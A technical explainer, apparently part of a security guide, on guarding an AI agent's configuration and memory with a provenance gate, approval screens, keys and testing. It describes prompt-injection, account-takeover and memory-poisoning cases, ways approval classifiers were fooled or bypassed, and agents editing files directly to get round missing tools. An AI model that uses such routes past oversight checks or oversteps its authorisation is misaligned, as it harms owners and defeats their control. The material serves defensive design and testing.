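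Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing* describes two methods. Usually the attackers posed as a Signal chatbot and asked the victim for a PIN or verification code. In the other, they abused the function that links another device to an account. If a thief takes over Mara's account, he may lock her out, which she will notice. If he links a device instead, her account keeps working, and she might see *m4* in her chat history unless he deletes it first. The harness computes a correct MAC in both cases. Requiring a signature from her phone would stop both attacks, because neither a code nor a linked session contains her signing key.

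Owners also reach their agents through control panels, and a stolen control panel session can be more useful to an attacker than a stolen chat account. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that researchers at DepthFirst found in January 2026. OpenClaw's control panel connects to a gateway, the program that runs the agent. The panel accepted a gateway address from a link and sent the user's stored login token to that address when it connected. A malicious website could collect the token and use it to take control of the real gateway. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.1.29.

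#### Settings that sync from a stolen account

Pentera's *AI Double Agent* (2026) shows what an attacker can do without sending the agent a message. Pentera, a security-testing company, had gained access to a service that manages email for its customers. The researchers could use a login link or password reset sent to a victim's inbox to get into the victim's Claude account. They then planted instructions in Personal Preferences, a text that tells Claude how to behave and syncs to every device on the account. When the victim next used Claude Desktop, it followed the planted instructions and ran the researchers' commands through an extension the victim had installed.

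Putting the preferences in the locked class wouldn't have prevented this, because the researchers changed them by hand, as the owner would, so the agent never proposed an edit that a gate could refuse. A check when the preferences loaded could have caught the change if each device had kept a hash of the last version the owner approved on that device. The device would then show her any new text before using it. She would have to approve her own changes once on each device, or sign them once with her phone.

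Pentera reported the attack to Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic replied that preferences, skills and connectors can execute code by design, and that this was "expected functionality rather than a security vulnerability". It added that it already planned enhancements in line with Pentera's recommendations. Anthropic's threat model leaves the account holder responsible for securing the account, as does a provenance requirement that relies on the account alone.

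### The owner's device

Other people's text can get into the app on Mara's own computer, even though a message typed there seems much better evidence that she wrote it than one from a chat account. *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Desktop that let a link open the app, fill in a prompt and submit it after the user clicked the link, without the user pressing send. The prompt could begin with a harmless request for help with a trip and keep the real instructions folded out of view.

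If the app had signed every prompt it submitted, this one would have carried a valid signature. A device key therefore shows intent only if each signature requires a deliberate act. Anthropic's fix moves in that direction by making a prompt from a link wait for the user to read it and press send. The confirmation for a configuration edit should also show the whole text without collapsing any of it.

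Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes ClawJacked, an attack that gave a website even more control over OpenClaw. The gateway listened on the owner's computer and trusted connections from that computer more than others, but a script on any web page the owner visited could open such a connection through the browser. The script could try hundreds of passwords a second because the limit on guesses didn't apply to local connections. After guessing the password, it registered itself as a trusted device, and the gateway approved the registration without asking anyone. The script then had administrator rights and could instruct the agent as if it were the owner.

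OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The gateway hadn't logged the failed guesses, so an investigator would have had to start from the unfamiliar device. Mara's harness should treat the list of paired devices as part of the owner list, because any paired device can send messages as her.

### The harness and its keys

The harness writes the sender into each message record, and if it records the wrong sender, every later check is useless. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (May 2026) describes four flaws in OpenClaw. In one, OpenClaw accepted a flag called `senderIsOwner`, which the program making a request could set itself, without comparing it with the login session. A program on the same computer with a valid access token could therefore claim to be the owner and control the gateway's configuration and scheduled tasks.

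A MAC would not have helped against this flaw, because the harness would have stored "owner" as the sender and computed a correct MAC over a false record. According to OpenClaw's advisory, as reproduced by Corgea, the gateway now gives owners and non-owners separate tokens and determines the sender's status only from the token. In any message store, the sender field has to come from whatever authenticated the request, never from the request's contents.

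According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026), a non-owner using one local route into OpenClaw could skip both the rules that reserve tools for the owner and the hooks that run before a tool call. Such a hook is an obvious place to put a provenance gate, but even a gate with no errors could have been skipped there. This is another reason to let only the gate's own process write to the configuration files.

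The other flaws in Cyera's report show how an attacker might steal the harness's MAC key. One exposed environment variables, and another let an attacker inside the sandbox read files outside it. An attacker could have stolen a key stored in either place. With the key and write access to the message store, the attacker can forge messages from Mara. She can find the forgeries by comparing the store with her chat service's history, which doesn't contain them.

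None of these flaws exposes a private key stored on her phone. Secure hardware in the phone can also stop anyone from copying the key, although a thief who can unlock the phone may still be able to use it. But an attacker who controls the harness can make it accept an unsigned edit. Only a check on a separate machine with sole write access to the configuration would still block that edit.

### The owner's trust

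An attacker can also persuade Mara to send the message herself, without compromising any channel. Pentera's attack did this when the victim had no suitable extension. Claude displayed a false error message with instructions to install one and a link to a real installation page. After the victim installed it and asked Claude to try again, the attackers' command ran.

Suppose someone breaks into the supplier's email account and announces new bank details. Mara believes the email, tells her assistant to save the details, and confirms the new account number on her phone. No form of signature helps, because every record is true and she meant what she wrote. The gate can still show her that the account number came from an email and differs from the one it would replace. She would discover the fraud if she called the supplier on a phone number she already had, which would take a few minutes for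 each change of bank details.

### What an approval screen can hide

Even when the owner approves an exact change, they see only what is on the screen, while the harness carries out what the request contains. An attacker who can alter the screen can show the owner a different change from the one in the request.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives four conditions for an approval that avoids this problem:

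1. A trusted program outside the agent writes the description from the real action and ignores the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes every fact that matters to security, such as where data will go.
3. The agent can't draw over the approval screen or answer it.
4. The approval works only for the action it described.

The second condition is hard to meet for shell commands. Weng built a program that describes commands and marks any it can't interpret as uninspectable. It gave no warning for 10.0% of a public collection of 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary Unix tools, and it marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable. If it trusted more tools, it would mark fewer normal commands but miss more abuses. Weng's prototype covers the description and the link between approval and action, but it assumes that the screen is protected and that every action is intercepted.

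Most configuration edits are short pieces of text, so they are easier to show than shell commands. The gate can show the old and new lines side by side. A skill that contains scripts is hard to show in the way shell commands are, which is another reason for its separate code review. Weng's property covers only whether the screen is accurate, and an owner can still misunderstand an accurate description.

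#### The Bybit theft

The largest known cryptocurrency theft depended on an approval screen. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction, and the signers used a web interface made by another company, Safe{Wallet}.

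According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the attackers compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and added code to the interface that acted only on Bybit's transactions. When a signer approved a routine transfer, the code swapped in a different transaction, obtained the signature, and restored the original details. Rivas and colleagues infer that the web page kept showing the intended transfer. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, also reports that the signers saw a legitimate transaction.

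The attackers' transaction carried valid signatures from authorised people. It changed the wallet's configuration without moving any money itself, replacing the stored address of the program that controlled the wallet. From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' program.

The signers' wallets probably displayed some of the altered data, but in a form that people can't easily read. One visible difference was the type of operation, though this was weak evidence of tampering because Bybit had legitimately used the same type in January. Requiring three signers gave little more protection than requiring one, because they all relied on the same interface.

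Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet that could only make transfers would have given the signers readable requests. They also suggest a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. Both ideas apply to Mara's gate. The fewer kinds of change it accepts, the more clearly it can describe each one, and a fixed rule against replacing its own program blocks the replacement even when everybody has approved it by mistake.

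### Confirming the change on separate hardware

For edits that could do serious harm, the gate can require a signature made with a passkey, a signing key that a device releases only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The cryptocurrency wallet company imToken describes a proof of concept called Sigil, developed with OpenClaw. Sigil pauses a sensitive action and builds a card from the actual request, with fields such as the amount and recipient. The user receives the card through the chat app Telegram and approves it with a passkey. The signature covers the card's content, works once and soon expires.

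A thief who can type in Mara's chat account can't give this approval, so *m4* would fail if the gate required it for new contact addresses. Sigil also prevents the agent from controlling the display by using a separately registered page in a sandbox. imToken published no tests against attackers, so its account describes the design but doesn't show how well it withstands attacks.

Mara needs her phone with her, and malware that controls its screen might show her a false card. A dedicated signing device with its own small screen avoids the false card, but it costs money, and long memory entries are tedious to read on it. The trouble is worth it for edits that already need her approval of the exact change, and for changes to standing instructions that affect where data goes.

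### Adding a second channel

The gate can instead require two messages that arrive by different routes. Suppose an attacker gains control of Mara's chat account in 2% of years and of her second channel in 1%. These figures are invented for illustration. If the two events are independent, the chance that both happen in a given year is

> 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

That is one hundredth of the risk for the chat account alone. The calculation slightly overstates the risk from random thefts, because the attacker must hold both channels at the same time. The risk is higher than calculated if someone targets Mara and starts on the second channel as soon as he has the first.

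Now suppose that the chat app and the second channel are both on her phone. Let *c* be the chance that someone takes control of the phone, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of losing each channel in some other way. Then

> *P*(both) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*

If the totals stay at 2% and 1% but the phone accounts for half a percentage point of each, the chance of losing both channels rises to about 0.51%, some 25 times the earlier figure. If the phone accounts for all of the second channel's 1%, an attacker who has the second channel always has the first as well. The chance of losing both is then 1%, so sending two messages for every important edit only halves Mara's risk.

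Two channels can also share an inbox. If Mara uses email as her second channel, and a link sent to the same inbox can reset her chat account, whoever controls the inbox controls both. A desktop app logged in to her chat account doesn't count as a second channel, because it uses the same account. To find these overlaps, the builder can list everything a thief could reach from each device, inbox and phone number. A hardware key kept in a drawer at home shares little with her chat account, but Mara can't use it when she is travelling.

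### Waiting periods and second approvers

A gate can also delay an accepted edit and notify the owner in the meantime. If Mara had received a notice that a new accounts address would take effect in 24 hours, she could have cancelled the change before any invoice went out. The notice has to go to every address on file before the edit, including any the edit would remove. Otherwise, the thief could change the contact details first and receive the warnings himself.

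Delaying a change requires no new device and works even when the attacker holds a valid key, but Mara has to read the notice in time. The attacker can wait until she is on a long flight, or send so many harmless edits that she stops reading the notices. Legitimate changes are delayed too, so the method suits edits that are rarely urgent, and not changes like shorter replies, for which a day is too long to wait.

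A company can require two people to approve each change. This protects against a stolen account and against one person's misplaced trust, since the second person may not have seen the misleading email. The approvers need separate accounts and devices, time to review the change, and, as the Bybit theft showed, separate programs to display it. A colleague who approves whatever Mara has already approved adds delay without adding protection. For a private person, having a second approver means letting a relative or friend see her settings and block changes to them.

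### Changing the owner list

A thief who can add his own account to the owner list no longer needs Mara's account, and he can remove hers from the list. Similar changes have happened in practice. The tester in *Agents of Chaos* reassigned administrative access, and the ClawJacked script registered itself as a trusted device. The owner list therefore needs stricter rules than ordinary settings.

The arrangement below is one possibility for Mara. The waiting times are examples, and a company with staff on call could shorten them.

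| Change | What it requires | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent, or withdraw a message | Any one owner account or key | At once |
| Save a preference | A message from an owner account | At once |
| Connect an account, install a skill, change payment details | The exact change, signed with a registered key | At once |
| Add an owner account, key or paired device | The same, plus a notice to every existing account | After three days |
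| Remove an owner account or key | The same | After three days |
| Replace a lost key | A recovery code, plus a notice to every existing account | After seven days |

Changes that only limit the agent should be quick and easy, so that the owner can stop it from a borrowed phone with little proof of identity. A thief with access to one of the owner's accounts could stop it too, which is a nuisance but doesn't let him give it instructions. Handing control to someone new should be slow, because it is the step a thief needs most.

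Objections to pending changes are harder to handle. Suppose the thief holds one of Mara's keys and she asks to remove it. If any key can cancel a pending change, he can keep cancelling her request, and if none can, he might remove her keys before she reacts. One solution is to let an objection freeze the owner list and pause the agent until someone produces stronger proof, such as two of the three keys Mara registered at the start.

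### Revocation

Once Mara has learnt of the theft and paused the agent, she should revoke the stolen account or key so that the gate rejects anything new from it. Changing a password may not end open sessions, so she also has to remove linked devices, paired devices and login tokens one by one. If the thief got in through her email, she has to secure the inbox first, or he can reset the account again.

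Withdrawing *m4* deals with only one message. The thief may have sent others that she hasn't noticed, and they will stay valid until they expire. The harness should let her withdraw every message sent from the account since a time she chooses, then find and undo the edits that relied on those messages. She seldom knows exactly when the thief got in, so the safe choice is the last time she was sure that she alone had control. This also withdraws some genuine messages, which she will have to send again.

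The harness has to timestamp each message on arrival using its own clock. If the gate used a time supplied by the signing device, a thief with the key could backdate a new message to before the theft.

### Lost keys and locked-out owners

Any protection against a thief can also lock Mara out. If she loses her phone or forgets a PIN, the gate will reject her messages as it would the thief's. An owner who can't correct a wrong payment address has lost control of her agent, just as if someone had stolen her account, and the agent may go on acting on the old settings.

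The next table compares four arrangements of keys. It assumes that each year a thief has a 2% chance of getting any given key and Mara has a 5% chance of losing it, and that all these events are independent. These figures are also invented.

| Keys needed | A thief gets control | Mara gets locked out |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 2% | 5% |
| Either of two | 3.96% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 9.75% |
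| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.73% |

Requiring both of two keys gives the best protection against theft but almost doubles the risk of a lockout. Requiring any two of three keys lowers both risks compared with a single key. Mara could keep one key on her phone, one on a hardware token at home and one with her sister. The figures assume that the keys are kept apart, since losing a handbag that held all three would mean losing them all at once.

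Attackers can also get onto the owner list through account recovery, and they already look for recovery credentials. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) updated the earlier warning in June. According to Security Affairs' *New FBI Alert*, the attackers had shifted their main effort from stealing verification codes to stealing the recovery keys for Signal backups. A convenient recovery method can undo much of the work of securing the owner's keys. If a link sent to Mara's inbox is enough to replace her passkey, anyone who controls the inbox can sign as her.

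Mara can instead print a recovery code when she sets up the assistant and keep it at home. The gate stores only a hash of the code, accepts it once, and allows few attempts. Using the code starts the seven-day wait and sends a notice to every account and device on the list, so that Mara can object if someone else has found it. If she has reported a theft, the agent should stay paused during the wait. If she has only lost her phone, the agent can keep running under its existing settings while the gate refuses every edit that needs the missing key.

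Mara may lose the code as well. If she runs the harness on her own machine, she can still stop it, edit the locked files by hand and register a new key. Anyone else with administrator access to the machine can do the same. If a company runs the agent for her, its support staff have to decide whether the caller is Mara, and a thief who has read her messages may answer their questions better than she can. Staff should therefore be able to start the waiting period for her but never shorten it.

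## Testing the requirement and measuring its cost

A gate that refused every edit would stop all injections but make Mara's assistant useless. Anyone deciding whether to accept an implementation should therefore test it with edits the owner wants and edits an attacker wants, and measure how much trouble the gate causes the owner.

### Matched pairs of edits

Test cases are most informative in pairs that differ in only one respect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test systems that approve a coding agent's shell commands. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also has a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two apart.

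Six existing systems allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and shows the approver what the command did. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the matching safe tasks.

A provenance gate needs two kinds of pair:

| Kept the same | Wanted edit | Injected edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edit | Mara writes "refunds go out every Friday", and the agent saves it | A stranger's email contains the sentence, and the agent cites an unrelated message from Mara |
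| The message | Mara writes "connect my work calendar", and the agent adds the address her employer uses | Mara writes the same, and the agent adds an address from a stranger's email |

The gate passes a pair only if it handles both edits correctly, so a gate that accepts every edit or refuses every edit passes none. CIK-Bench and WhisperBench supply ready-made attacks, but the tester has to write the other edit in each pair and move CIK-Bench's prompts out of the owner's chat.

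Someone other than the builder should write many of the test cases. Weng's command checker let none of the 22 attacks in its own test set pass silently, but it missed 10% of the attacks in the independent collection. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own test set while missing common abuses.

Most of these tests don't need a live model. A script can stand in for an agent that already believes the stranger and send edits and citations straight to the gate. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested a system this way that checks the chain of permissions behind each action. They ran 2,560 attacks based on 32 kinds of fault, such as a reused permit or a lost source label, along with 700 harmless tasks and 200 ambiguous ones. The system handled every case as intended. They describe this as a test of conformance, not an estimate of the risk from real attackers.

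They also switched off individual checks, which reopened between 4 and 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, depending on the check. A tester can switch off a provenance gate's checks in the same way. If no test fails when the expiry check is off, the tests don't cover expiry.

### Trying every write path

For each entry in the configuration inventory, the tester tries to add a harmless marked line through every tool and program that could write to it. These include the agent's settings tool, its shell, a script inside a skill, a scheduled job and another agent in the same folder. After each attempt, the tester restarts the agent and searches its context and settings for the mark. The mark should appear only if the edit is logged as accepted by the gate.

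Some configuration changes leave the protected file untouched. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) demonstrates this with a deployment file that ran a script, which read its permissions from a third file. After the deployment file was approved, someone edited the third file to add administrator rights. A gate that had recorded only the deployment file's hash still ran the command, while one that had recorded all three files' hashes blocked it. A skill that reads a separate settings file could have the same weakness.

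The tester should also try to reclassify an entry, for example from gated to free. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested edits to the rules for sharing data between organisations. Six edits changed only how the data was classified, and all six changed what the rules permitted without altering the rules' text.

### Running the test across several sessions

An attack on an agent's memory may have no visible effect for days. In a study in IEEE Access, Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The attacks used chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering or slow drift. The colleague explains in *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (Homeland Security Newswire) that backdoor and slow-drift attacks could get past evaluations of individual steps because their effects appeared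 only in later interactions. The researchers constructed the attacks themselves, so the study doesn't show how common such attacks are.

A check on one step can catch only what is visible at that step. A note that someone's requests "have already been approved" does no harm until that person makes a request. Several notes can also be harmful only in combination. *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) found that defences which check memory entries as the agent writes them let both kinds through.

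A provenance gate has an advantage here because it rejects any entry that lacks an owner message, without having to predict what the entry will do. Delayed attacks can still work through the agent's free notes, or through a linked document that changes after the owner approves the link. Slow drift can happen even through edits the owner confirms. If Mara agrees twenty times to raise a $500 payment limit by 5%, the limit ends up at about $1,327.

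A suitable test might last five sessions. A hostile email arrives in the first, the next three consist of ordinary work with a restart and a context summary, and the fifth contains a request meant to trigger the harm. After each session, the tester compares the configuration with both the original and the previous version. The test should continue even if the gate refuses a change early on. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти*, an article about the study on the Russian technology site iXBT, recommends testing the memory write, the agent's replies and its later tool use as one sequence.

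### Attackers who know the rule or hold the channel

Attackers can read the code of an open-source gate, so the tester should give the simulated attacker the code, the inventory and the judge model's prompt. The attacker may rewrite an attack after each refusal, up to a fixed number of tries, and succeeds if the gate accepts any of them. If each try has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

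The builder will fix whatever the attacker finds, so the retest should use attacks the builder hasn't seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this with auto mode, the part of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that approves actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo shared one set of attacks and held back another. After Anthropic's changes, auto mode caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

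The tester then repeats the procedure while able to send messages from Mara's chat account. The gate will accept most ordinary edits, and if it doesn't, it may be rejecting Mara's own edits for the same reason. This test is useful for showing whether new accounts and payment details still need a signature from her phone, and whether changes to the owner list are still delayed. The tester also measures how long someone reading the daily list takes to notice the false edits, and checks whether recovery removes them without losing edits Mara wanted.

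### What to count

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Injected edits accepted | The share of injected edits reaching the gate that it saved |
| Wanted edits refused | The share of wanted edits that the gate refused outright |
| Edits with no traceable message | Configuration changes that no log entry links to a valid owner message |
| Owner confirmations per week | Every question sent to the owner, including those she never answered |
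| Added delay | The time from proposal to saved edit, reported separately for edits with and without a question |

The first measure leaves out attacks that never reached the gate because the model did not act on them. The tester should report those separately, since a different model may be easier to deceive. The third measure requires comparing the files themselves, because edits that bypassed the gate won't be in its log. Any such edit is a reason to reject the implementation until the builder has explained it.

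Counting weekly confirmations requires a trial with real owners and their normal mail. Delay is easier to measure, and it is usually small when nobody has to answer a question. Zheng and Yang's system took a median of 7.17 milliseconds to produce, verify and execute an approved action. A judge model takes longer, and an owner who is asleep may not answer for hours.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) proposes an acceptance rule for guardrails that also suits a gate. The guardrail must block the forbidden effects, return usable decisions, and still allow a set of lawful requests that the tester fixed in advance. It fails if any request in that set stops working, even if it improves elsewhere. Testers should run the tests several times because results can vary. One small model's review always returned usable decisions, but in one run it allowed more forbidden effects than a simpler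 review, and in another it lost six earlier successes.

### Reading small samples

Suppose the gate accepts none of 60 injected edits. The true acceptance rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 60 attempts the bound is about 5%, and for 300 it is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

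The same calculation applies to wanted edits. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they run, and reports that the default settings blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The true rate of blocking legitimate actions could still be almost 6%. With the strictest settings, the system blocked 18 of the 50.

Repeating the same attack adds less information than trying a new one. Anthropic commissioned a test of auto mode that ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against its Opus 5 model, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%, but if repeats of a scenario always had the same outcome, it would be about 4%.

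Both bounds cover only attacks like those tested. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Rehberger later got different attacks past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four of five runs, depending on the version.

### Why most refusals will be mistakes

Injected edits will be rare in ordinary use. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 proposed edits are injected, and that the gate refuses 95% of those and 4% of the other 995. It then refuses 4.75 injected edits and 39.8 wanted ones on average, or about 45 altogether:

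> 4.75 / (4.75 + 39.8) ≈ 11%

About eight in nine refusals are mistakes, although the gate catches nearly every attack. The table shows two ways to improve it.

| Gate | Injected edits refused | Wanted edits refused | Refusals per 1,000 edits | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 4% | 45 | 11% |
| Catches every attack | 100% | 4% | 45 | 11% |
| Makes fewer mistakes on wanted edits | 95% | 1% | 15 | 32% |

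Catching the last few attacks hardly changes what Mara sees. Wrongly refusing fewer wanted edits makes each refusal more worth her attention, as long as the gate doesn't accept more injected edits as a result.

### How people answer repeated requests

A builder can have the agent ask the owner instead of refusing a change, but people tend to approve such requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the August announcement gives 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people weren't reading them.

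Anthropic's controlled study is stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They caught the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

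The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an owner would. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its automatic approver does better than people. Even so, the true figure would have to be much higher than 5% for the protection to be useful.

People also turn off requests for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The tester should therefore record how often owners loosen the authentication requirement's settings during a trial.

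### The stress test of auto mode

Auto mode's original design allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder without review. A classifier, a language model with instructions about what to block, judges shell commands and most other actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them.

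Anthropic reported that the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. A judge model in a provenance gate can make the same mistake when an agent cites *m2*.

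In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on requests of this kind. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of system administration work. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which things the agent could change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct one.

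| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% (95% interval 73.8–87.4%) | Not given in the abstract |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The other 93 actions, 36.8% of the total, were edits inside the project folder and never reached the classifier. When the usual command-line program was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying files to get the same effect. On tasks to clean up old files, auto mode missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions. Anyone testing a gate should therefore remove the usual settings tool and see what the agent tries next.

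Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The test dates from April, and Anthropic announced in August that it had since given the classifier more information about the project, so the current version may do better. Anthropic didn't mention the test in that announcement, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

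Auto mode caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study but only 19% of unauthorised actions in the stress test. One reason is that some file edits skipped the classifier. Another likely reason is that the danger was visible in the commands themselves, while judging the unauthorised actions required knowing what the user had authorised. Most configuration edits also require that knowledge, so a builder shouldn't let a judge model alone decide whether to allow potentially harmful ones.

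### When fewer questions protect more

Suppose the gate asks Mara about every edit, and she declines only 5% of injected ones, like the testers after 50 prompts. If it asked less often, she might decline 17%, like the testers early in a session. Let *s* be the share of injected edits that the rarer questions cover, and assume at first that the gate accepts all the others. Asking less often then stops more attacks if

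> 0.17*s* > 0.05, or *s* > 29%

A provenance gate can do considerably better because it doesn't have to accept every edit it doesn't ask about. It refuses edits with no owner message and saves Mara's own words without asking, so it has to ask mainly about text she didn't write. The tester should measure *s* with an attacker who knows the rule and will therefore try to design edits that avoid a question.

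Even 17% is low, so each question also has to be easier to judge. Mara can't evaluate "Allow changes to MEMORY.md?" without seeing the exact change and its source. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests people do engage with some kinds of question. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would notice an attack.

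Neither Anthropic nor Weng tested whether better descriptions help people catch more attacks. A builder can find out by recruiting owners who agree to occasional test questions, showing half of them the short description and half the full one, and comparing how many planted edits each group declines.

An attacker may also try to wear the owner down by triggering many approval questions, a risk Zhu and Wang include in their threat model. Auto mode stops and returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. For Mara's assistant, the gate could instead pause the run after a few refused or declined edits and send her one message identifying the email the assistant had been reading.
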